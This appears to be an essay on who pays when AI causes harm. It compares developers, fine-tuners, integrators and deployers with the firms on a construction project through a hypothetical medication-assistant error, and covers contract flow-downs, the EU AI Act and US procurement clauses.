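# Who Pays When AI Causes Harm: Comparing AI Supply Chains with Construction Subcontracting

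## The companies in a building project and in an AI product

An AI product is usually the work of several companies. One trains a large general-purpose model, another may adapt that model, a third builds it into an application, and a fourth puts the application in front of customers or staff. Legislatures and courts have only begun to work out which of these companies has to compensate a person hurt by an AI product, and how the companies split the bill.

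The construction industry has had much longer than the AI industry to work out who pays for harm. A large building can involve dozens of firms, most of which work for other firms rather than for the client, and when a ceiling falls on someone, lawyers have to work out which firm pays. The industry and the courts have developed contract terms, insurance arrangements and liability rules for this problem. Some of these may carry over to AI, but others clearly do not.

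Hardly anyone has compared AI supply chains with construction subcontracting. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault to AI systems, describes an AI liability literature that covers negligence, product liability, analogies to employers' responsibility for their staff, and the incentives that liability creates along the supply chain. That description does not mention construction. The comparison is therefore only an analogy and does not describe what courts already do.

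### Who does what on a building project

The owner orders and pays for the building. The owner might be a hospital, a supermarket chain or a property developer. Traditionally the owner also hires the designer, meaning the architects and engineers who draw the building and specify what goes into it.

The head contractor signs a contract with the owner to deliver a finished building at a set price and by a set date, and the owner calls it when something goes wrong. It often does little of the physical work itself. It hires subcontractors for the piling, steel, wiring and roof, who may hire their own subcontractors. Product manufacturers make the boilers, windows and cable. They sell to any buyer, often through a merchant, and usually don't know which building their product will end up in.

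Each firm usually pays and instructs the firms in the tier below it. The head contractor invites bids, chooses a subcontractor, tells it what to build, inspects the result and holds back payment if the work is poor. In a design-and-build contract, the head contractor also takes on the design. On some British projects, the owner's architect has picked a "nominated" subcontractor that the head contractor then had to hire, which made the head contractor answerable for a firm it did not choose.

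### Who does what in an AI product

The foundation model developer ("the developer") trains a general-purpose model that other companies build on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well-known examples. A fine-tuner takes an existing model and trains it further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset, to change how it behaves. An integrator builds a model into an application or service. The deployer uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to the public. "Upstream" means towards the developer and "downstream" means towards the deployer.

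The names for these companies are not settled. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the firm that adapts the model the "deployer", and complain that the EU's AI Act uses the same word for the organisation they call the user. Anyone comparing two documents on AI liability should check the definitions first.

Not every product has all four companies. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's model through an API (an interface over which one program sends requests to another), and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. Its medical example is a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The tool's maker buys a voice recognition model from another company, so that doctors can dictate their comments,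 and supplies the combined product to a hospital. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's maker fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the fine-tuning. One company is therefore both fine-tuner and integrator, and the hospitals, whose data shaped the model's behaviour, fit none of the four roles.

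The best counts of chains like this cover openly published models. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced how models descend from one another on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download. Up to February 2026, they found 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a base model that stays fixed. That is more than eight adaptations for every base. Another 14,455 models were mergers, made by mathematically combining the weights of several parents. Most models had few or no descendants, a small minority had a great many, and about 44 per cent of all the models in the network belonged to one connected cluster.

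*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an earlier study of 1.86 million models on the same site, also found sprawling family trees. Further down the trees, licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or "copyleft" terms (copyleft requires that later versions stay open). The documents that describe each model also get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, which makes it harder to prove later which company did what.

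Hugging Face is a poor guide to business relationships, though. Many of its models are experiments that no customer will ever use, and models that companies sell only through an API do not show up as downloads. The fullest map of these relationships is in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated search of news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them.

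The map looks more like a network than a line. OpenAI appears on it as a research lab, a supplier of models and the deployer of its own chatbot. ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, so a company can depend on a developer with which it has no direct deal. The network also has loops, because data from users at the bottom often goes back into training at the top. The best-connected tenth of 1,204 companies accounts for about 85 per cent of the recorded relationships between companies that concern models.

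Some of that lopsidedness comes from the method. The search started from 36 large model providers, so it covers the companies closest to them best. It counts announced relationships instead of money, and it misses private deals. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) also points to concentration. It examined 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of them ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the frontier labs and some Chinese firms in the sample ran their own models.

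### A wrong dose and a bill for $2,000,000

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers an AI assistant that answers questions about their medicines. An integrator built the assistant on a fine-tuned model. The assistant gives a patient the wrong dosage, and the patient follows the advice and is injured. The damages come to $2,000,000.

| Company | Role | What it did | Its contracts |
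|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Deployer | Offered the assistant to patients | With the integrator |
| Integrator | Integrator | Built the assistant and supplied it to the chain | With the chain, the fine-tuner and the developer |
| Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner | Trained the developer's model further | With the integrator |
| Developer | Foundation model developer | Trained the general-purpose model | With the integrator |

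The cause of the wrong dosage is unclear. The developer's model may have learned a wrong figure in its original training. The fine-tuner's data may have contained an error. The integrator may have connected the assistant to an outdated drug leaflet, or the pharmacy chain may have had the wrong weight on file for the patient. Each explanation traces the error to a different company, and more than one could be true.

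### How the law reaches these companies

Under the rule of privity, a contract normally binds and benefits only the parties to it. The pharmacy chain can therefore sue the integrator for supplying a bad assistant, but it has no contract with the developer. The owner of a building ordinarily has no contract with a subcontractor either. Contract claims therefore usually run between adjacent parties in the supply chain, though there are exceptions. Since 1999 English law has let the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it, and American courts protect outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit.

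The patient can sue a company for negligence without having a contract with it. The patient has to show that the company owed a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. The harm must also be of a kind that the company could reasonably have foreseen. This requirement gives developers a good deal of protection, because people can use their tools for almost anything. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise over the phone.

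English lawyers seem to lean the same way. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on unsettled points of law, concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement covers England and Wales and does not bind the courts. The conclusion is also limited to unforeseeable harms, and a developer that knows its customer is building a medication assistant will struggle to argue that a wrong dose was unforeseeable.

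Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable however careful it was, provided the patient proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Jurisdictions disagree about whether software is a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and defective components. It is harder to determine when an injured person can use such rules against a supplier several steps up the chain, and a separate body of law on component suppliers addresses that question.

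All of this concerns liability to the patient. How the companies share the cost afterwards is a separate question, though discussions of AI liability often confuse the two. Suppose the patient sues only the pharmacy chain and wins $2,000,000. The chain pays, and the patient's case is over. The chain then tries to recover the money from the integrator, by suing on their contract or through contribution, the right of a party that has paid to recover the others' shares. The integrator will in turn try to recover from the fine-tuner and the developer.

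Contract terms matter a great deal when the companies later divide the loss among themselves, but very little when the injured person first makes a claim. Contracts divide a loss between a deployer and its supplier, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, but they do not allocate it to the person harmed. A clause in which the integrator accepts all responsibility for medical uses may save the developer a large sum, but it does not stop the patient from suing the developer, because the patient never agreed to it.

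American product liability law roughly follows these two steps. Wang and colleagues explain that every business in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves the businesses to sort out who ultimately pays. Colorado's 2026 AI statute is a rare example of a rule written specifically for AI that divides responsibility among businesses. In certain discrimination cases, it does so among "developers" and "deployers" according to their relative fault. It would not help with the pharmacy, since a wrong dose is not discrimination.

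Dividing the loss also makes proof more difficult. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a similar group of companies, in which one supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It objects that each company's proportional contribution to a harm is hard to prove under joint and several liability, the rule that each wrongdoer can be made to pay the whole loss. That is true, but the difficulty falls mainly on the companies. Under that rule, the patient has to show that a defendant's wrong was a cause of the injury, but not what percentage it contributed. The company that has paid $2,000,000 needs the percentages to divide the loss with the others.

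### Subcontractor, manufacturer or designer?

Most of the companies behind the AI product are easy to match with parties to a building project. The pharmacy chain resembles an owner who orders a building and then opens it to the public. The integrator resembles the head contractor, because it promises the chain a working product and assembles it from other firms' contributions. A fine-tuner that does a job for one integrator resembles a subcontractor.

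The developer is harder to place, and the choice matters because each role carries a different standard of liability. In England, a designer ordinarily promises only reasonable skill and care. A subcontractor that supplies materials along with its work usually also guarantees that the materials are of good quality, even if it was careful. A manufacturer is strictly liable to anyone injured by its defective product. A claimant would therefore have to prove that the developer was careless if it is treated as a designer, but not if it is treated as a manufacturer.

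**As a subcontractor.** This comparison fits the contracts, since the developer sits below the integrator, supplies part of the whole and has no contract with the pharmacy chain. Unlike the other comparisons, it also reflects that the developer is often still at work when the harm happens, whereas a window manufacturer's involvement mostly ends with delivery. A company that sells access through an API runs the model on infrastructure it owns or manages, so it performs a computation each time the patient gets an answer.

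A subcontractor prices a particular job and follows drawings for it. The developer of the model behind the medication assistant did neither, because it finished the model before anyone had the idea for the assistant. Older kinds of AI were closer to subcontracting. Wang and colleagues contrast general-purpose models with task-specific systems, such as a tool that scores job applicants, whose developers know the final use and often work closely with the customer. The subcontractor comparison suits those systems well, and it also suits Brown's third arrangement, in which a supplier builds or fine-tunes a system for one customer.

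**As the manufacturer of a building product.** This comparison fixes that weakness, because a manufacturer designs a window once, sells it to thousands of buyers and learns little about where it goes. Reed and colleagues make a similar comparison, citing earlier work that likens AI supply chains to those of manufacturers who put other firms' parts into their own goods. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) applies India's consumer protection statute to the AI supply chain and finds that data providers and model developers could count as "manufacturers", fine-tuners as "sellers", and companies that only use a fine-tuned model as "service providers". The working paper leaves open whether the statute's product liability rules would suit the chain in practice.

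This match is imperfect because a window, unlike an AI component, remains a separate part after it is installed, so an engineer can remove it after a leak and test it. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from the finished model which ancestor contributed what. Wang and colleagues see the same problem in the law, since the rules on component suppliers assume that the component remains distinguishable from the larger product. Building products also come with specifications, so an engineer can use a steel beam's grade to look up what load it will bear. Brown's review found that AI models are so new and complex, and change so quickly, that their features are difficult to standardise or even specify precisely. An integrator has no equivalent grade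 to check when deciding whether a model is fit to answer dosage questions.

The developer of a foundation model can be compared to the designer of a building. A mistake in a drawing reappears wherever builders follow it, and a flaw in a foundation model can likewise turn up in every application built on it. Much of the developer's contribution is also judgement about what to train on, what to test for and what the model should refuse to do, which looks more like an engineer's work than a factory's.

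An architect draws for a known client and site, and the contractor can read the drawings. A competent contractor may notice a beam that is plainly too thin before anybody builds it. A company that integrates an AI model into a product has no comparable plans to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even after harms occur, they can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, in part because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

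A developer that sells a general-purpose model seems closest to a manufacturer, although it keeps running the model after the sale and may alter it. A company's role also depends on the deal. A developer that sends its own engineers to tailor a model for one hospital group is much closer to a subcontractor. A fine-tuner that publishes its model for anyone to download, as a great many do on Hugging Face, is closer to a manufacturer.

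European data protection law shows what can go wrong when legal labels do not fit the facts. It makes the "controller" of personal data mainly responsible and treats a "processor" as a subordinate that follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain that a business which buys an AI service is likely to be the controller, while the provider can present itself as the processor. A small company with no AI expertise and no access to the model can therefore be treated as the party in charge, even though a much larger company built and runs the model. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh what the contract says about these roles, but this helps only if somebody litigates or a regulator investigates. Calling the integrator a "head contractor" carries a similar risk, because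 the name suggests a control over suppliers that the integrator may not have.

### One supplier, thousands of customers

A head contractor selects a roofing firm for one building. The contractor can ask for references, demand changes to the method of work and send someone to inspect it. If the two disagree and part ways, the contractor can usually find another roofer. An AI developer sells the same model to many customers at once, which changes the relationship in two ways.

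A roofer's mistake ruins one roof, but if an AI service performs badly for some group of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness, as Cobbe and colleagues point out with the example of facial recognition. The service's customers may not notice until their own product starts behaving strangely, and even then they may be unable to tell where in the chain the problem began. With the medication assistant, the same faulty dosage could reach patients of other pharmacies through other integrators' products in the same week. Construction has a similar problem when a defective cladding panel or pipe is installed in hundreds of buildings, which is another reason to think of the developer as a manufacturer.

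The less obvious effect is on bargaining, because a provider with an enormous customer base depends little on each customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues describe how this imbalance lets providers use take-it-or-leave-it standard-form contracts, at least with smaller clients. Providers also reserve the right to change or withdraw the service as they please, and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. In a building project the head contractor usually presents its terms to the subcontractor, whereas in an AI chain the supplier presents its terms to the integrator, who clicks to accept them. This makes it hard to manage liability by passing contract terms along the chain, because the integrator has little power to insist on them.

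Brown similarly concludes that some small British businesses will not have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, even though they supply services directly to customers.

This is easy to overstate. Cobbe and colleagues published their analysis in 2023, and the market has grown a great deal since, although Wang and colleagues still described the "immense market power" of a few upstream providers in 2026. Large buyers presumably negotiate, but it is hard to know how much they win because the public record that Cen and colleagues searched leaves out private deals. Integrators can also shop around more than they once could, and nine of the 30 products in the Agent Index let users choose between models from different providers. If the pharmacy chain picks the model, the provider resembles a nominated subcontractor, and the integrator may fairly ask why it should answer for the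 choice. The head contractor is not always the strong party on a building site either. A maker of specialised lifts with a two-year waiting list can largely set its own terms.

The difference is greater with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. There may be no negotiation and no payment, and the developer may never learn that the integrator exists. The only legal link between them is then the licence that the integrator accepted by downloading the model.

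### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows which firms it deals with directly, and it may know which firms those deal with. Beyond that, it often does not know who is involved or where the data goes.

The pharmacy chain knows little about the AI supply chain beyond the integrator. It may have heard that the assistant runs on a well-known model, but it is unlikely to know what the fine-tuner did to that model or with what data. The developer sees an integrator's account and a stream of requests. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI services typically make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend.

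Reed and colleagues describe how this splits up the knowledge needed to prevent an accident. The developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that uses the system understands that setting best but may never hear about the known failures. Sometimes a supplier withholds what it knows for commercial reasons, and sometimes it does not know that it has created a risk. Some risks come only from the combination of several firms' work, so none of them could have found the problem by examining its own part.

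System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, are a simple case. Each organisation in a chain can add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only what it contributed, although any of these instructions can change the model's behaviour significantly. In the pharmacy example, the integrator might tell the assistant to answer only from approved leaflets, while a company further upstream tells it always to give a helpful answer. Each instruction is reasonable on its own, but no company has read both, and a patient whose medicine has no leaflet on file may get a guess.

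Training data can hide the same sort of clash. Hopkins and colleagues describe "hidden interactions" between components that lie further up the chain than a company can see. Suppose the developer's original training data already included the drug database that the fine-tuner used. The model has then learned from the same material twice and may be overconfident about those drugs. The fine-tuner cannot see the developer's data, so it has no particular reason to test for this. Asking suppliers for explanations is of limited help. In a case study modelled on a hiring tool with components from several firms, Hopkins and colleagues showed that explanations of the tool's predictions became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

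HubSpot's Breeze is a commercial example. Businesses use the platform to set up their own agents, and at the time of the Agent Index it ran only on OpenAI's models. The index describes each agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither can fully see or control what the other contributed. Customers cannot inspect the underlying model, and they may use their agents in ways HubSpot did not anticipate.

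The steel inside a finished concrete column is hidden too, and an owner may not know the name of a subcontractor three tiers down. But an inspector can look at the steel before the concrete is poured, and an investigator can cut the column open afterwards. The list of firms that worked on a building also does not change once the work is finished. Cobbe and colleagues note that the companies in an AI chain can differ from one request to the next, depending on what the user sends and which services the application calls in response, so the full chain for a given answer may be apparent only once the answer exists. The working relationship between two particular companies tends to be steadier, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

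Companies could find out more about the rest of their supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking the flow of data between firms and borrowing "know your customer" checks from banking, under which a provider would ask who is buying and for what purpose. A developer that asked would learn that its customer was building a medication assistant. But the checks reach only a step or two along the chain, so the developer might still not learn which pharmacy would use the assistant.

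## Passing obligations along the chain by contract

The owner of a building has no contract with a subcontractor three tiers down, but the owner's requirements usually reach that firm through flow-down clauses, which make a lower-tier firm accept obligations from a contract higher in the chain. AI companies also pass terms from one contract to the next, but those terms mostly start with the supplier rather than the customer.

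### How a flow-down clause works

Suppose a hospital hires a head contractor to build a new wing. Wherever a cable passes through a fire-resistant wall, their contract requires the head contractor to seal the hole with a tested product, photograph the seal and keep the photograph for twelve years.

The head contractor won't drill the holes itself, so it needs the electrical subcontractor to accept the same requirement. Because the main contract may run to hundreds of pages, most subcontracts adopt its terms by referring to it rather than copying them out, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Many American projects use standard forms from the American Institute of Architects (AIA). The AIA's general conditions, form A201, require the head contractor to bind each subcontractor in this way, and to have subcontractors do the same with their own subcontractors where appropriate. The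 head contractor must also let each subcontractor see the relevant documents before the subcontractor signs.

Under the 2017 edition of the AIA's standard subcontract, form A401, the subcontractor owes the head contractor whatever the head contractor owes the owner, and the head contractor owes the subcontractor whatever the owner owes the head contractor. If the hospital has to give the head contractor extra time after a late design change, the electrician can claim extra time from the head contractor.

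These obligations pass down only as far as they apply to the subcontractor's own work. Otherwise, every subcontractor would be obliged to build the whole hospital wing. The electrician, for example, has to seal the holes it makes for cables but not the plumber's holes.

The documents can also conflict. If the subcontract requires the electrician to keep the photographs for only six years, it prevails under A401, and the electrician can delete them in year seven. The head contractor still owes the hospital twelve years of records but can't hold the electrician responsible for the missing photographs. Many head contractors avoid this by using their own forms, which provide that the stricter requirement applies. Either way, the clause gives the head contractor a claim against the electrician but doesn't normally give the hospital one.

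### When a general reference is not enough

When a subcontract incorporates the whole main contract in one sentence, American courts have often refused to read that sentence as bringing in every term.

The US Supreme Court dealt with an early example in *Guerini Stone Co. v. P. J. Carlin Construction Co.* (1916). A subcontractor on a federal building in Puerto Rico sued the head contractor over delays. Under the main contract, the government owed the head contractor nothing for delays it caused. The head contractor argued that this exclusion protected it as well, because the subcontract referred to the drawings and specifications for the main job. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a contract that refers to another document for a particular purpose adopts it only for that purpose. The subcontract referred to the drawings and specifications to show what work the subcontractor had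 to do and how.

New York courts take a similar approach even when a subcontract clause incorporates the whole main contract. The clause binds the subcontractor to terms about the scope, quality, character and manner of its work. Terms about other matters, such as dispute resolution or indemnity, generally bind the subcontractor only if the subcontract specifically incorporates them.

An integrator might use the same shortcut by writing that the pharmacy chain accepts "all applicable terms" of the integrator's AI suppliers. If a court treated that line like one in a New York building subcontract, the chain would probably have to follow restrictions on how it uses the assistant, but not a developer's arbitration clause. This is a guess based on the building cases, but an integrator that needs a particular term would be wise to spell it out.

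### Terms that US law requires

On US federal projects, the parties can't choose all of the terms that pass down to subcontractors. Clause 52.244-6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lists the terms a contractor must put into its subcontracts for commercial products and services. *44.403 Contract clause* requires officials to insert that clause in contracts that are not themselves for commercial products or services. A contract to build a courthouse would normally include it, so if the head contractor orders lifts from a manufacturer's catalogue, the listed terms go into that order.

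Most of these terms concern public policy. They have included protection for whistleblowers and a ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky. They do not cover how well the lift has to work.

The clause also limits the terms the government requires in subcontracts for commercial goods to those listed, whatever else the main contract contains. SamSearch, a procurement website, says in its commentary on the October 2025 version that contractors may add only a minimal number of other terms, and warns that unnecessary government terms create friction with suppliers. The number of mandatory flow-downs for these subcontracts has still grown, from four in 1995 to 27 in January 2025, according to CGP (2025), a trade association.

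A term reaches the bottom of the chain only if every firm passes it on. In its terms for suppliers on US government work, Honeywell therefore tells each supplier to put the appropriate clauses into its own subcontracts and purchase orders. If a firm omits a clause, the firms below it may escape the obligation. American courts will read some mandatory clauses into a government contract that leaves them out, but have generally been unwilling to do this for subcontracts.

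### Terms that start with the AI developer

In an AI chain, most of the terms companies pass along come from the developer. Under OpenAI's business terms, the customer is responsible for what its end users do and must not let them break OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic's commercial terms also require customers and their users to follow its usage policy. To bind the patient, the integrator has to put matching restrictions into its contract with the pharmacy chain, which then has to put them into the terms patients accept.

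Some of these restrictions apply to the case of the wrong dose. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires companies whose products give medical guidance to consumers to have a qualified professional review the guidance before it reaches the consumer, and to disclose that they are using AI. A company whose assistant sends dosages straight to patients would probably breach both policies.

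The integrator has no pharmacists, so to comply it needs the chain, which has plenty, to promise that a pharmacist will check the assistant's advice. Much like a flow-down in construction, this gives the chain a duty that fits its part of the work, and a pharmacist who kept to it might well have caught the mistake. But the chain may have bought the assistant to save its pharmacists time, so an integrator that wants the sale has some reason to leave the requirement in a linked document that nobody at the chain will open.

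Usage policies also differ from building terms in that they mainly restrict what customers may do with the model and contain very little about how accurate it has to be, whereas the hospital's requirement describes the finished work, down to the seal around each cable. The pharmacy chain cares about accuracy and can make the integrator promise that every dosage will match the approved leaflet. The integrator will rarely get the same promise from the developer, but it still has to pass the developer's usage restrictions on to the pharmacy chain.

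The developer can also change its terms later. If the hospital wants thicker fire seals halfway through the job, it has to order a change, and the head contractor normally gets more money and time. AI developers keep their usage policies on web pages, and their contracts require customers to follow the current version. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced new versions in autumn 2025. An integrator with a three-year contract to supply the pharmacy chain might find that the chain never agreed to the latest restriction and wants a discount for accepting it. The integrator can avoid this by making the chain accept the policy "as amended from time to time", but this commits the chain to following rules that haven't been written yet.

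The developer can at least enforce its terms against an API customer. Where a head contractor would withhold payment from a subcontractor, a developer can suspend the customer's account, which may shut down the customer's whole product. The integrator has no comparable leverage over the developer because its bargaining power is weaker, as the previous section described.

### What EU law makes suppliers provide

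The EU has tried to strengthen the integrator's position by law. Under the AI Act, most duties for a "high-risk" AI system fall on its "provider", the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the pharmacy example, that is probably the integrator. A provider often can't comply without information from its suppliers, and Article 25 obliges them to help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote parts of that article. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

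Paragraph 2 of Article 25 covers cases where one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The company that does so can become the provider, under conditions that a later section explains. The original company then loses that status for that system but must still cooperate. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original company must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. The information about failure modes may be the most useful of these, since an integrator would otherwise have to discover them by trial and error.

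However, the first company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the usage policy might be enough. A developer that sells only a model could also argue that it never put an "AI system" on the market, because the Act distinguishes models from systems.

Under paragraph 3, a manufacturer that sells a regulated product under its own name counts as the provider of any high-risk AI system that is a safety component of the product. This puts the manufacturer in a similar position to a head contractor, who answers to the owner for parts that other firms made.

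Paragraph 4 is harder to avoid because the opt-out in paragraph 2 doesn't extend to it. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies that provider with an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to this list, which makes it clear that foundation model developers are covered.

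Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies it has never heard of. Article 25 doesn't specify whether the licence that comes with the model would count. A licence that only lists forbidden uses would hardly set out what technical help the integrator will get.

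Under the amending regulation, breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 can also attract the Act's middle tier of fines, which for large companies go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would be the closest equivalent in AI to the AIA's standard forms. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expects the contracts to cover testing, logging, model updates, audit rights and support after incidents, among other things. A small integrator will struggle to get all of that from a large developer, although the developer can no longer reply that it has no legal obligation.

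None of this applies yet, because the amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside certification under EU safety law. The medication assistant would fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs such certification. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit Article 25 for certified products where the law on those products gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

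However, developers already owe integrators some documentation. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build on them enough information to understand well what the models can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

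That list doesn't include test results. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to record the results of their evaluations for regulators, who can ask to see them. An integrator could argue that it needs similar information to understand the model's limitations, but the developer can answer that some of it is a trade secret, which the article protects. The documentation duty also doesn't apply to models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a "systemic risk". Some open-weight developers will therefore need a written agreement with integrators under Article 25 but won't have to give them documentation under Article 53.

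The amended Act lets companies building on a model lodge a complaint, with reasons, against its developer (Osborne Clarke, 2026, annotated copy), so an integrator that gets nothing from the developer can complain. An electrician has no such right against a head contractor who withholds drawings. For a small company, a complaint could be more realistic than a lawsuit.

### A buyer large enough to set the terms

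The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has written its own AI terms and made suppliers respond to them. It released the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Under that draft, officials would have to put the clause into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

In June GSA published a narrower version for contracts in which a large language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its requirements had to flow down through the whole supply chain, including to companies with no part in the main contract. PubKGroup's summary lists four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. A subcontractor would take on only the obligations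 relevant to its role. In construction, the same limit means an electrician has no obligations for the holes a plumber makes. The GSA obligations included a ban on training models with government data and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A contractor that downloads a model has no subcontract with the developer in which to include the clause. If the contractor runs the model on its own servers, the developer also never handles the government's data, so most of the obligations would have no purpose. It would make more sense to apply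 them only to whoever operates the model.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "deviation", which is an authorised departure from the standard purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause incorporates some of the public comments. It took effect on 19 October, as Robles (2026) had reported it would in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

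The clause shows that flow-down from the client is possible in AI if the client is big enough. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the part that combines notice of a model change, access to the new model, and tests the buyer can run, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A single pharmacy chain doesn't, though an association of pharmacies might get further with shared standard terms. Pharmacies would also have to add terms on accuracy, because GSA's drafts mainly dealt with protecting the government's data, and a system whose data is secure can still produce a wrong dose.

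### Enforcing a licence against someone who downloads the model

Open-weight licences vary widely in what they require users to pass on. Google's 2024 terms for its first Gemma models contain a flow-down clause. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the recipient, and give the recipient a copy of Google's terms. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, also from 2024, requires distributors to supply a copy of the licence, which adopts Meta's acceptable use policy. That policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires users to tell people about known dangers of their AI system. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use.

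Restrictions can also get lost as others adapt a model. On Hugging Face, adapted models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they are based on. A fine-tuner can't legally grant rights it never had, but a company that finds the fine-tuned model labelled with a permissive licence may not know that the original came with conditions.

Suppose the integrator runs a downloaded model and breaks a licence term against unsupervised medical advice. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but would have to show that the integrator agreed to the terms. This is fairly easy if the integrator clicked "accept" before downloading, but much harder if it got a copy from a third party that didn't display the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US federal appeals court held that people who downloaded free software had not agreed to licence terms that appeared further down the page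 than the download button.

Copyright could fill the gap, since it doesn't depend on agreement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But that case concerned code written by people, and American copyright law protects only human authorship. It is uncertain whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, qualify.

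A developer that wins a claim for breach may still have trouble stopping the use of its model. Meta's licence lets it terminate the agreement after a breach and requires the user to delete the model, but Meta has to rely on the user to do it. Google's Gemma terms reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but that right is difficult to exercise over a file on someone else's server.

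The developer also has little reason to pursue the integrator. A head contractor pursues the electrician about a missing fire seal because the hospital will otherwise make the head contractor pay for it. The developer of a free model has no client demanding that the integrator comply, and it loses little money when the integrator breaks the rule. The patient has the most to gain from enforcing the rule but has no contract that would allow it. The patient's lawyer could still cite the rule in a negligence claim, as evidence that the integrator had read a warning about unsupervised medical advice and gone ahead anyway.

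## When one company must answer for everyone's work

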